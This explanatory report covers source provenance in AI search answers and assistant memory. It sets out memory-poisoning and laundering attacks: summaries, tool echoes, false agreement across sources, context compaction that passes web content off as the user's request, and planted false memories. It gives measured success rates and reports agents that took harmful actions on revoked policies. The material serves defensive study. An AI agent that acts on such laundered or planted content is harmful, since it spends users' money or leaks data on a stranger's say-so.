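In a newer audit, the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, on 1,609 factual questions (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). The overviews answered 91% of the questions correctly, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited sources. Oumi also compared 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment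 also showed better answers without better citations.

Oumi sells the technology behind its automatic checker, but its staff also verified a sample by hand. The checker used only the excerpts that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on a page. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some reference answers were wrong.

Other audits have found fewer problems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, cites a study by Xu and colleagues, who judged about 11% of 98,020 claims to have insufficient support. Oumi's figure for individual claims was 33%. The audits used different questions and standards, so neither figure is a general error rate for assistants.

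### Who wrote the cited page

Even a faithful citation usually names only a page, and members of the public wrote many of the pages that assistants cite. In Oumi's audit, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. In the EBU audit, Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers, 58% of them from Wikipedia. The German broadcaster ARD found assistants citing its audience forums instead of its news articles.

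A reader who follows a link to such a page may still have to search for the source of the claim. The EBU describes an answer in which Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader could follow every step and still not learn who had made the claim.

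An AI may have written a cited page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 responses from four AI search services on politics, health and the environment. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a detector could classify 19,154 of the cited pages and labelled about 16% of those as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and the label does not identify who published the text or why.

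In the Harbour Clinic example, the provenance record names the account "quayside77", but the user sees only a link to the directory. Wikipedia and some other sites keep a public history of edits, where a reader could look for the account that added a sentence. On a forum, the username is next to the comment, but a link to a thread with 200 comments does not show which one the assistant used. Either page may also have changed since the assistant read it. To lead a reader to the contributor, the citation would have to point to the specific comment or page version, which is possible only if the assistant stored which one it was when it retrieved the text.

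## How do memory systems record where a memory came from, and what do users see?

An assistant usually saves its own rewording of what it read. To explain where a memory came from, the system has to keep the original message, link the memory to it, and keep that link correct as it edits the memory. Most memory systems that researchers have examined do only part of this, and consumer assistants often show users a summary without the messages it came from.

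### Why a stored memory rarely matches its source

Many memory systems use a language model to write their entries. In a step called extraction, the model reads chats, documents or emails, picks out facts that seem worth keeping and writes each one as a short sentence. It may later rewrite that sentence or merge it with others.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and revises what it has stored as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", a sentence the user may never have typed.

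A memory can appear in a different language from the conversation it came from. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Google's Gemini assistant in Afrikaans that she has two cats. The fact then appeared in English in Gemini's summary of what it remembered about her, so searching her chats for the English sentence would not have led her to the conversation.

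Zep (2026), which sells memory software for AI agents, argues that storing one source identifier with each fact is inadequate in three situations. A fact may draw on several sources. The system may identify "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person and merge two entries that had different sources. New information may also replace a fact, in which case the record should show what replaced it. Zep has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds for any system that extracts and merges facts in this way.

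Extraction also drops details. In an example from Zep's *Context You Can Trace, Filter, and Trust*, a hospital record lists a patient's penicillin allergy as severe and names the doctor who confirmed it. The extracted fact is only "Patient has a penicillin allergy". The system could have extracted the same sentence from a patient's passing remark to a chatbot, so a clinician would need the original to tell the difference.

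### How Graphiti keeps the links

Zep's open-source software, Graphiti, stores memory as a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines. Zep describes three parts:

- **Episodes** are the raw chat messages, documents and data records, which Graphiti keeps exactly as they arrived.
- **Entities** are the people, places and things that the model finds in the episodes. They are the points of the graph.
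- **Facts** are dated sentences attached to the lines between entities.

Graphiti links each entity to every episode that mentions it, and each fact to every episode that contributed to it. It saves these links while it builds the graph, so nobody has to reconstruct them from logs.

Suppose an assistant that uses Graphiti saves the altered directory page about Harbour Clinic on 3 March. On 9 March, a user writes: "Harbour turned me away today. Apparently they don't do walk-ins any more." The graph might then contain these entries:

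| Part | Content | Linked episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Harbour Clinic | Directory page, chat message |
| Entity | Walk-in patients | Directory page, chat message |
| Fact | "Harbour Clinic does not accept walk-in patients" | Directory page, chat message |

The model first extracts the fact from the page. When it reads the chat message, it has to work out that "Harbour" means Harbour Clinic. If it creates a separate entity for "Harbour" and later merges it with Harbour Clinic, the merged entity keeps the links from both. The message repeats a fact already in the graph, so Graphiti adds the message to that fact's list.

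An auditor can follow the links and read both episodes in full, including details that the stored sentence leaves out, such as the user's "apparently". The auditor still has to judge whether the model understood the episodes correctly.

Now suppose that on 20 March the assistant reads a notice that the clinic welcomes walk-in patients. Graphiti keeps the old fact but marks it as invalid, with a date and a link to the notice. It stores when a fact was true separately from when the system learned it, so an operator can look up both what was true on 15 March and what the assistant had on record that day.

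These dates work better for facts that change, such as a patient's address, than for claims that were false from the start. In this example, someone reading the graph could conclude that the clinic refused walk-ins until 20 March, when it never did. To correct the history, someone would have to recognise that the original claim was wrong.

### Deleting one of two sources

The user may realise her mistake and ask the operator to delete her message. According to Zep, Graphiti removes a fact only when no remaining episode supports it. The directory page still supports the fact about Harbour Clinic, so that fact stays in memory unless the operator deletes the page as well.

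Graphiti's rule treats sources as alternatives, which is the *d* + *m* case in the database notation introduced earlier. The rule gives the wrong result when a fact needs both sources, which is the *d* · *m* case. Suppose the page claims that all clinics run by a company called Bayside have stopped taking walk-ins, and the chat message mentions that Bayside runs Harbour Clinic. If the model combines these into the fact that Harbour Clinic has stopped taking walk-ins, deleting either source should remove that fact. A plain list of episodes does not show that the fact needs both, so Graphiti's rule would keep it until both were deleted.

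Graphiti also writes a summary for each entity. Zep acknowledges that Graphiti does not rewrite this summary after a deletion if other episodes still support the entity. The summary of Harbour Clinic could therefore keep repeating the false claim after the fact itself was deleted.

The other limit is that a fact marked invalid stays invalid even after the source that contradicted it is deleted. Suppose the memory had correctly recorded that the clinic takes walk-ins, and the altered directory page then contradicted it. Deleting the page would remove the false fact but not restore the true one. Doyle's truth maintenance systems would have re-evaluated the true fact as well.

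### What other memory systems keep

Zep's design covers much of what Wang and colleagues recommend in their survey. They argue that every memory should be stored with the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the system transformed that evidence, a confidence level and an update history. If a system does not save this information when it writes the memory, a later check can examine only the memory's wording.

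They also want systems to distinguish between raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. The user's message about being turned away is a raw observation, and the sentence about walk-in patients is an extracted fact. A system might also infer that she prefers clinics with appointments. This inference could be wrong even if everything she wrote was true, so she would need to know that the system guessed it.

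The survey rates seven memory systems, though not Zep's. The systems store different things: Generative Agents, for example, keeps observations and later reflections on them, Reflexion keeps written feedback on failed attempts, and Mem0 extracts and consolidates facts from conversations. All seven at least partially support tracing how memories are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or fully supports checking a memory against its evidence. Wang and colleagues say these systems mainly aim to improve recall, personalisation, efficiency or coherence.

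The tools that scored higher on those two points monitor an agent from outside its memory. Fides and NeuroTaint, which track how untrusted information spreads through an agent, received full marks on both. Agent-Sentry, which builds a provenance graph of an agent's actions, received full marks for checking evidence and partial marks for conflicts. The researchers assigned these ratings using their own judgment, without an independent second rater.

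These records also have no common format. Wang and colleagues list a unified format among the field's open problems. Until developers agree on one, a company that changes its memory software may have to convert its old records or lose them.

### Withdrawn facts that still shape answers

Marking a fact as invalid helps only if the software checks the mark before giving the fact to the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old company policy and the policy that replaced it. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved text to an agent and recorded whether the agent took an action that only the old policy allowed.

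The researchers ran each of nine scenarios ten times with each of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it.

Two setups returned the old policy with a mark that the software could have checked. Graphiti did this by default, but Mem0 normally hides expired facts and did it only after the researchers changed a setting. Agents using these setups followed the old policy in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

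Shen and colleagues gave the agents only the text of each fact, without its dates or status, so the agents could not tell which policy was current. The researchers describe this setup as standard for such applications. The search also ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. The researchers suggest that the old policies had more absolute wording, which the search favoured.

They then tried several safeguards on the same two setups:

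| Safeguard | How often agents followed the old policy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the agent's chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing facts marked as revoked before the agent reads them | 0% |

The researchers gave the check on chosen actions the text of the revoked policies, which a real product would not have. Removing the marked facts worked every time and needs only a simple filter, so the missing step is easy to add where the software can read the mark.

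The 43% figure comes from scenarios designed so that the old policy permitted something harmful, so it should not be taken as the rate for ordinary use. Agents took the harmful action in 81% of trials when their other instructions did not address it, and in 13% when those instructions prohibited it. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the prohibition may not explain the whole difference.

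In the main test, Shen and colleagues also stored the old policy as already revoked wherever the software allowed it. In everyday use, a system has to detect that a new document contradicts an old one. When the researchers supplied plain text instead, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six. Agents took the harmful action in 10% of trials on Graphiti and 45% on Zep. Mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies and never marked the old one. A correction about Harbour Clinic might therefore sit in memory beside the false claim, with nothing to show which is current.

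Zep's result was worse partly because the tested edition, Zep CE, recorded that a policy was revoked but did not pass this status to the application. Other editions may differ, since Zep's own materials show a retrieved fact with its dates of validity.

Shen and colleagues conclude that these systems need a check on whether a fact is still current, which provenance alone does not provide. The old policy came from the company, so it would pass a check on its origin. The arrival time in a provenance record can still help. The researchers built a guard that compares retrieved facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. An early version used the search ranking to order facts that had no dates. On one system, it withheld the new policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict when it cannot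 determine which is older.

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show their users

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said that these memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". A user could read and delete a note but could not trace it to the message it came from.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave paying users a way to reach the original chats. In TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026), a reviewer asked ChatGPT what he had been asking it a year earlier. It described his questions about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn, and a "Sources" button opened links to the conversations, so he could check the answer against his own words. This was an easy case because he had asked about past chats. Sources are harder to identify when a memory influences an answer about something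 else without being mentioned.

OpenAI addressed that case in May 2026 with "memory sources", the list that can appear under a personalised reply. At launch, OpenAI warned that the list might be incomplete and, according to VentureBeat, promised to make it more complete.

VentureBeat calls ChatGPT's list of sources "model-reported context" and warns that it could contradict companies' logs of what their AI systems retrieve. If the model writes the list itself, the list is weaker evidence than a log. OpenAI's help page does not explain how ChatGPT chooses which sources to list.

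The list may also lead only to a saved memory, which ChatGPT may have put in its own words. OpenAI's help page explains how to correct or delete a saved memory but does not mention a link from it to the original chat. To remove the information completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. A user with hundreds of chats may struggle to find the original one.

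ChatGPT also has a memory summary, where users can read and correct an overview of what it remembers. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources it does not display individually. The summary could therefore omit Harbour Clinic while ChatGPT still uses the claim. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source.

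Google introduced a similar summary for Gemini on 10 November 2026. According to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026), it is officially for adults in the United States who have a Google AI plan, but it also worked on a free account elsewhere. Ellis reports that it includes details from connected apps as well as chats. The page she describes presents statements about the user in Gemini's words. If the page included a statement that Harbour Clinic had stopped taking walk-ins, the user could not tell from that statement whether it came from her own message or someone else's email.

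Users can edit the summary by typing an instruction. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats, it could no longer say how many she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats. She also found that when asked what it remembers, Gemini gives inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers.

Anthropic's Claude has offered a memory since autumn 2025. At launch, it too showed users a summary that they could read and edit.

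| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories, 2024 | Short notes, with no link to a conversation |
| ChatGPT links to past chats, January 2026 | The original conversation |
| ChatGPT memory sources, May 2026 | A partial list of chats, notes, files and emails, some of which the user can open |
| ChatGPT memory summary, June 2026 | A summary that may leave out details |
| Gemini memory summary, November 2026 | A summary in English |
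| Claude memory, at launch in 2025 | An editable summary |

A link to an original chat also works only while the chat exists. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). If a memory lasted longer than that, the user could no longer check the conversation it came from. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her copy. The company may therefore still have the original text behind a memory after the user's link to it has stopped working.

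### Moving memories to another assistant

A memory can also lose its source when a user changes assistants. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, describes two ways to bring information into Gemini. To import memories, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which summarizes what it knows about her. She then pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves the details. To import conversations, she uploads a ZIP file of her chat history.

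The pasted summary is the old assistant's account of its own memory. Suppose it includes the line "Harbour Clinic does not take walk-ins". Gemini could record that the line arrived in an import on a certain date, but the summary may not show whether it came from a chat, a web page or an email. If Gemini labelled the import as the user's own message, a stranger's claim would get the same trust level as something she had written herself. This would be accidental provenance laundering, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

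Importing memories from another assistant could also carry over planted ones, such as instructions that companies put behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. If the old assistant had saved one of these instructions, its exported summary might list the company as one of the user's preferences. The new assistant would have no record that this preference came from a button the user had clicked.

Importing the chat history preserves much more than importing the summary, because the new assistant receives the original conversations and can extract facts from them again. The new assistant may still lack the web pages, files and emails that the old one read, and the links between those sources and the old one's memories. A user who wants to keep her sources would do better to import the chats and keep her own copy of the file.

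## Does a source label survive when the system rewrites what it read?

A source label that exists only as words in the text usually disappears when a model condenses that text. The label can survive if the software around the model stores it separately and copies it to whatever the model writes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes provenance loss, in which the label disappears, from laundering, in which the claim also seems to come from a better source than it did.

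Laundering can happen inside a single assistant as well as when a user moves her memories to a new assistant. It matters most when the assistant can take actions, because a more trusted source label may let a stranger's claim trigger an email or a payment.

### Three ways to get a better label

Suppose the person who altered Harbour Clinic's directory entry also wrote that patients must now pay a $20 deposit on a certain booking site. The page arrives with the label "external", so an assistant that can use the user's bank card should not pay because of the page alone. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes by which such a claim can lose that label:

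| Route | What happens to the deposit claim | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The assistant reads the page and saves the claim as a note in its own words | Assistant's note |
| Tool echo | A clinic-finder tool that the operator trusts copies the directory entry into its results | Trusted tool |
| False agreement | The attacker repeats the claim on a forum and a review site, and the system counts three sources that agree | Confirmed claim |

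The first route takes an attacker little effort because memory software routinely rewrites text. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark of this failure, includes a memory-writing prompt modelled on the Mem0 software. Its instructions are to write each memory as one short declarative sentence and not to add provenance metadata. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested Mem0 with four different models and five phrasings of an uncertain claim. Every model stored at least four of the five as confident statements.

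When a system rewrites what it read, casual remarks are the most likely to lose the words that show a claim's standing. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites a count by Kwon in which 55% of memories drawn from conversational hearsay had lost those words, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

Labels can also disappear within one long session. When a conversation gets too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier turns with a summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Any web page content kept in the summary then appeared where security software looks for the user's own request.

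Whether a source label survives also depends on how the software prepares the conversation for the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that a planted approval was mistaken for the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials on five coding tools that first turned the conversation into plain text. This happened in no trials on four other tools, which kept each speaker's role as separate data.

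In the tool route, the records can mislead even when every one of them is accurate. The clinic finder did return the text, and its signature is valid, but it got the claim from the directory. The third route works only if the system treats agreement as evidence without checking whether the sources are independent, which is hard to determine.

### No more authority than the weakest source

Information-flow control is a long-established computer security method for this problem. Each piece of data carries a label, and the software works out the label of anything made from it. If a program combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to work by Denning in 1976. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents that keep information between requests, and gives the example that a summary of an untrusted email is also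 untrusted.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, built a "memory firewall" on the same principle. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform itself has recorded an approval:

authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

Here *q* is a single claim in a memory, and each *o* is something the assistant observed, such as a page or a message. The firewall has six trust levels, from lowest to highest:

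1. Unknown
2. External
3. Trusted tool
4. User history
5. User-confirmed
6. System

Suppose the assistant combines an earlier chat with the directory page and saves this note: "The user goes to Harbour Clinic, which takes a $20 deposit on its booking site." The chat counts as user history and the page as external. The rule gives each claim its own level:

| Claim | Sources | Authority |
|---|---|---|
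| The user goes to Harbour Clinic | Chat | User history |
| The clinic takes deposits on that site | Directory page | External |
| The user's clinic needs a deposit from her on that site | Chat and directory page | Lower of user history and external, so external |

Before the assistant acts, a gate compares the level of the relevant claims with the risk of the action. Searching or reading needs only external authority. Opening a saved workflow or navigating to an account needs user history. Sending an email, deleting a file, buying something or changing a password needs user confirmation. The assistant could therefore use the note to look up the clinic, but not to pay the deposit.

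If the user approves the payment in a dialog, the platform records her approval for that payee and type of action. The approval does not raise the authority of other claims in the note. The words "confirmed by the user" on a web page have no effect, because the gate reads only the fields that the platform wrote.

The gate must also identify which memories support an action. It first looks for memory identifiers in the proposed action. If it finds none, it compares the action's account, file or web address with those in the stored records. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. Output from a trusted tool gets the trust level of the least trusted data the tool read, which closes the second route.

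### Testing the firewall

Xu and colleagues tested the firewall in two stages. First, an agent read outside content and a model turned it into memories. Then, in a later task, the agent retrieved a memory and could take a high-risk action that the user had not requested. The table shows how often the agent took such an action when Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote the memories. The third group adapts tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools.

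| Protection | Synthetic attacks (30) | Attacks designed to evade filters (30) | AgentDojo-based attacks (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 49% |
| Filter for prompt injection | 93% | 93% | 49% |
| Filter for risky content | 20% | 93% | 28% |
| Memory firewall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The content filter blocked half of the legitimate actions in the synthetic group and missed nearly all the attacks designed to evade it. The firewall allowed every legitimate action the user had confirmed. When other models wrote the memories, the success rate of synthetic attacks without a defense ranged from 27% to 100%.

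Source labels could be lost even when few attacks succeeded. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, only 8% of the AgentDojo-based attacks succeeded, but 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. Those memories could still affect a later task or a more compliant agent.

Writing the source into the memory's text did not solve the problem either. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B include readable notes about sources but removed the gate, 97% of synthetic attacks succeeded, compared with 87% without the notes. *Manufactured Confidence* also found that keeping an attribution in the text gave no protection.

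The firewall's perfect scores follow largely from how the tests were built. In the largest, with 3,680 web pages, the researchers labelled every page as external and supplied a recorded confirmation only for the harmless actions, so a gate that requires confirmation could not get a case wrong. The test confirms that the software follows its rule, but a real platform would also have to assign the labels correctly.

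When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabelled 10% of risky actions as read-only, 11% succeeded. Missing labels were safer because the firewall treats them as unknown. With 20% of source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the gate blocked 19% of legitimate actions.

### Why a better text filter would not be enough

Content filters might seem to need only better training. Fei and colleagues proved that there is a limit to what any check can do if it sees only text. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the check lets an action use a value from a legitimate record, such as an account number, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it does so for an attacker's record. Then

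*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(L, A).

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical. An attacker who copies the format and typical values of genuine records can reduce it to 0, and any text-only check will then accept both kinds equally often. A genuine clinic might also use the same words as the altered page to ask for a deposit on a booking site.

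This helps to explain a pattern in experiments by Fei and colleagues. When leading models summarised a conversation, they often flagged planted instructions, because an ordinary document has little reason to give orders to an AI, but they rarely flagged a planted account number. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and a planted notice gave a different account. A second model then read the summary and wrote rules for which payments to allow. The rules allowed the notice's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When the rule-writing models worked from the user's own words instead, their rules never allowed it.

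To fix this, Fei and colleagues give the two parts of the system different texts. The agent reads the summary, while the software that sets its permissions reads only the user's original messages, which it authenticated on arrival. This protects the choice of payee if the user named one herself. If she leaves that choice to a document, someone still has to authenticate the document's source.

### Finding out which sources a note used

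The least-trusted-source rule is easy to apply once the software knows which sources support a claim, but a language model mixes everything in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem, and says that for now we can only assume the output carries the labels of all its inputs.

That assumption is safe but wasteful, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges. If an untrusted directory page is in the prompt when the user mentions a penicillin allergy, the note about her allergy is also marked untrusted. Some designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions and having a second model read it. Others identify which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone.

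Ouyang and Hou use the weights in their derivation links instead. Their ranks run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new note inherits the worst rank among the parents whose weight is above a threshold:

rank(note) = max { rank(*p*) : weight(*p*) > threshold }

With a threshold of 0.3, a directory page with a weight of 0.5 passes its external rank to the note, but a page with a weight of 0.2 does not. If no parent is above the threshold, the note becomes trusted. An attacker can therefore get the page's claim trusted by making the page's influence look small.

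Repeated rewriting can also remove a source label. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight of the one before it. The fifth link's weight is about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the fifth rewrite loses the external label. A lower threshold would keep the label, but would also let sources with little influence taint more notes.

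In the simplest version, every item the assistant had just retrieved counts as a parent with a weight of 1. This version blocked all three kinds of attack in a scripted test, whereas signatures alone blocked one. A stricter setting also refuses risky actions based on notes with no recorded parent. This closes a loophole, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the assistant acted on an instruction the user herself had saved.

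Checking each detail of an action separately lets a system complete some of the legitimate actions it would otherwise refuse. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate actions with both trusted and untrusted material in the prompt. A system that refused to act whenever untrusted text was present completed none of them. One that checked the source of each value, such as the payee or the amount, completed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. Where it could, it replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as a genuine bill.

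### Labels that rewriting cannot raise

Louck also assigns the label when content arrives, based on the channel it came through and never on its wording. Content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action with real consequences, but outside content cannot. A note that the assistant writes from outside content inherits the outside label, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received such content. Outside content therefore keeps its label however many times the system rewrites it.

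There are two ways to promote a claim. At least two independent trusted parties, such as a company's own register and a bank's confirmation service, can support it, or the user can approve the action. Her approval works only once and only for that tool, payee and amount. The system also logs its decisions in a way that makes later edits detectable.

None of the three routes would add support for the deposit claim under these rules. The assistant's note and the clinic finder's result would both inherit the directory page's label, and the forum thread and the review site are not trusted parties.

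Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's label by laundering it. Formally, a defence *D* gives each item *x* a label *D*(*x*), and it is malleable if some sequence of laundering steps *t* makes *D*(*t*(*x*)) higher than *D*(*x*). Three theorems follow:

- **Insufficiency:** a defence is malleable and allows a forbidden action if it decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can change.
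- **Necessity:** without a label fixed at the time of writing, a forbidden action is possible.
- **Sufficiency:** fixed labels, together with the two ways of promoting a claim, prevent every forbidden action.

The theorems apply to a small model of an agent, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted parties. A program called TLC checked them by going through every state the model could reach (3,270 states for the third theorem). Louck also used TLC to check that no single step from any state satisfying the safety condition could break it. Louck argues by hand that the theorems extend to any number of memories and sessions, and leaves a full machine-checked proof to later work.

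The first theorem applies only to derivation links that a rewrite can erase or improve. It does not apply if software creates the links and the model cannot remove them. Louck accepts that a scheme with labels tied to origin in this way would be a version of the same design.

Louck then compared five defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through and how often the defence allowed legitimate actions that trusted parties had supported.

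| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's fixed labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No attack succeeded against the fixed labels in 192 trials of each type, so the true success rate for each type under these conditions is probably below 2%. The drawback is that users are interrupted more often. Louck's system always asked the user to confirm legitimate actions that relied on outside information no trusted party had supported.

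The other defences in the table are Louck's own versions of published ideas. The single-session version treats stored memory as clean, so it was bound to fail against poisoned memory. The version based on derivation links loses the link when the assistant paraphrases a page. Ouyang and Hou's simplest setting would normally keep that link, because it records everything the assistant has just retrieved. The 47% figure is therefore weak evidence against their system in that setting.

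Louck also ran two tests with material from outside Louck's benchmark. The first recreated four published memory attacks, which succeeded in 38% of trials on unprotected agents and in none of 1,152 trials with fixed labels. The second used Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The labels survived because Louck's software kept them in a separate record, and attacks succeeded in half of the 96 trials without protection and in none with it. The evidence for Louck's system and for the firewall includes no independent replication.

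Like the firewall, this design depends on the platform to identify each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output arrives with a trusted label. When a claim needs promotion, requiring two parties limits the damage, but in Louck's test, attacks succeeded 67% of the time once two independent parties were compromised.

### False answers that pass the gate

Both systems check the assistant's actions but not its answers. Louck reports that false memories kept biasing answers at a high rate under every defence, including the fixed labels. Xu and colleagues' gate lets external memories support searching and reading. Under either system, the assistant would refuse to pay the deposit based on the directory but could still tell the user that Harbour Clinic no longer takes walk-ins. She might then travel with a sprained wrist to another clinic.

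False answers can also weaken the protection on actions, because both systems rely on the user's approval. A user whose assistant has already falsely told her that the clinic requires a deposit may approve the payment when a dialog appears. The dialog would help her only if it showed that the payment request came from an entry in a community directory. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a user into a genuine confirmation.

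## Can a system use source labels to decide what to retrieve?

A system could protect an assistant's answers as well as its actions by applying trust levels earlier, when it picks the memories the model will read. Assistants usually pick the memories closest in meaning to the user's question. They could also favour memories from trusted channels, so that an altered directory page would rank below something the user said herself.

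In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this idea in Aegis Memory, an open-source product from Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs. The default setting gave no measurable protection. A stronger setting helped against the attack but could also hide every true answer that came from an untrusted channel.

### What 360 false memories did

The test used LongMemEval, a public benchmark that hides the answer to each question among about 50 past chat sessions. Karunanidhi stored each exchange as a separate memory, roughly 250 per question. Aegis retrieved the 15 best matches, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or say that they did not contain the answer.

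For 120 of the questions, another model received the question and its true answer, then wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible false answer in the question's own wording. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The 360 planted memories made up about 1.2% of the total and contained no commands. They were labeled "untrusted", as if they had come from a web page or a tool, while the genuine conversations were labeled "internal".

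Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A planted memory ranked first for every question. Planted text filled 20% of the retrieved places, so all three false memories were among the 15 retrieved each time.

Karunanidhi treats this as a lower bound on the damage, because a determined attacker would refine the wording against the search system. But the attacker here had the exact questions, which a real attacker would have to guess. Guessing is easy for a question about a clinic's walk-in policy and harder for one about a stranger's playlists.

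### Why reading the text is not enough

Aegis screens content before saving it. The screen checks the content's format, looks for typical prompt injections and for passwords and other sensitive data, and can use a language model to judge the content. It rejected none of the 360 planted memories.

The screen did much better on the attacks it was built for. With Claude Haiku 4.5 giving the verdicts, it caught 83% of a sample of injections hidden in tool outputs. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, while two other detectors flagged 43% of them.

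However, the number of rejections doesn't include text that was flagged but not rejected. According to Quantify Labs' product page, *Aegis Memory*, the default settings only flag a suspected injection and leave the language-model check off. Karunanidhi says the planted text passed unflagged but gives a count only for rejections.

The case against text screening does not depend on that count. "The user has 15 playlists" and "the user has 20 playlists" differ only in the number. A screen could reject the false statement only if it already had the correct number, which would make the memory unnecessary.

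More training does not supply the missing knowledge. When Dash and colleagues retrained PIGuard, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor lowered the share of attacks it caught from 68% to 62%.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, gives an informal proof that an attacker can get past any fixed text filter on retrieved memories by adding one false claim to a fluent passage on the right topic. The result is similar to the limit Fei and colleagues proved, but applies to filters on retrieved memories. It does not hold for a filter that rejects everything.

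Confident wording doesn't show that a statement is reliable either. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) had a model score statements for how reliable they sounded. False statements that used words such as "confirmed" and "verified" scored 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote the false statements to score well, but an attacker could do the same.

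A screen has more evidence to use if it compares a new statement with existing memories. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such consistency checks as part of a benchmark with 1,227 cases. The checks stopped many single false records, but they did not reliably stop falsehoods spread over several harmless-looking records, or records that take effect only in a particular situation. A conflict also does not show whether the new statement or the older memories are wrong. If Harbour Clinic really stopped taking walk-ins, the genuine notice would contradict the older memories too.

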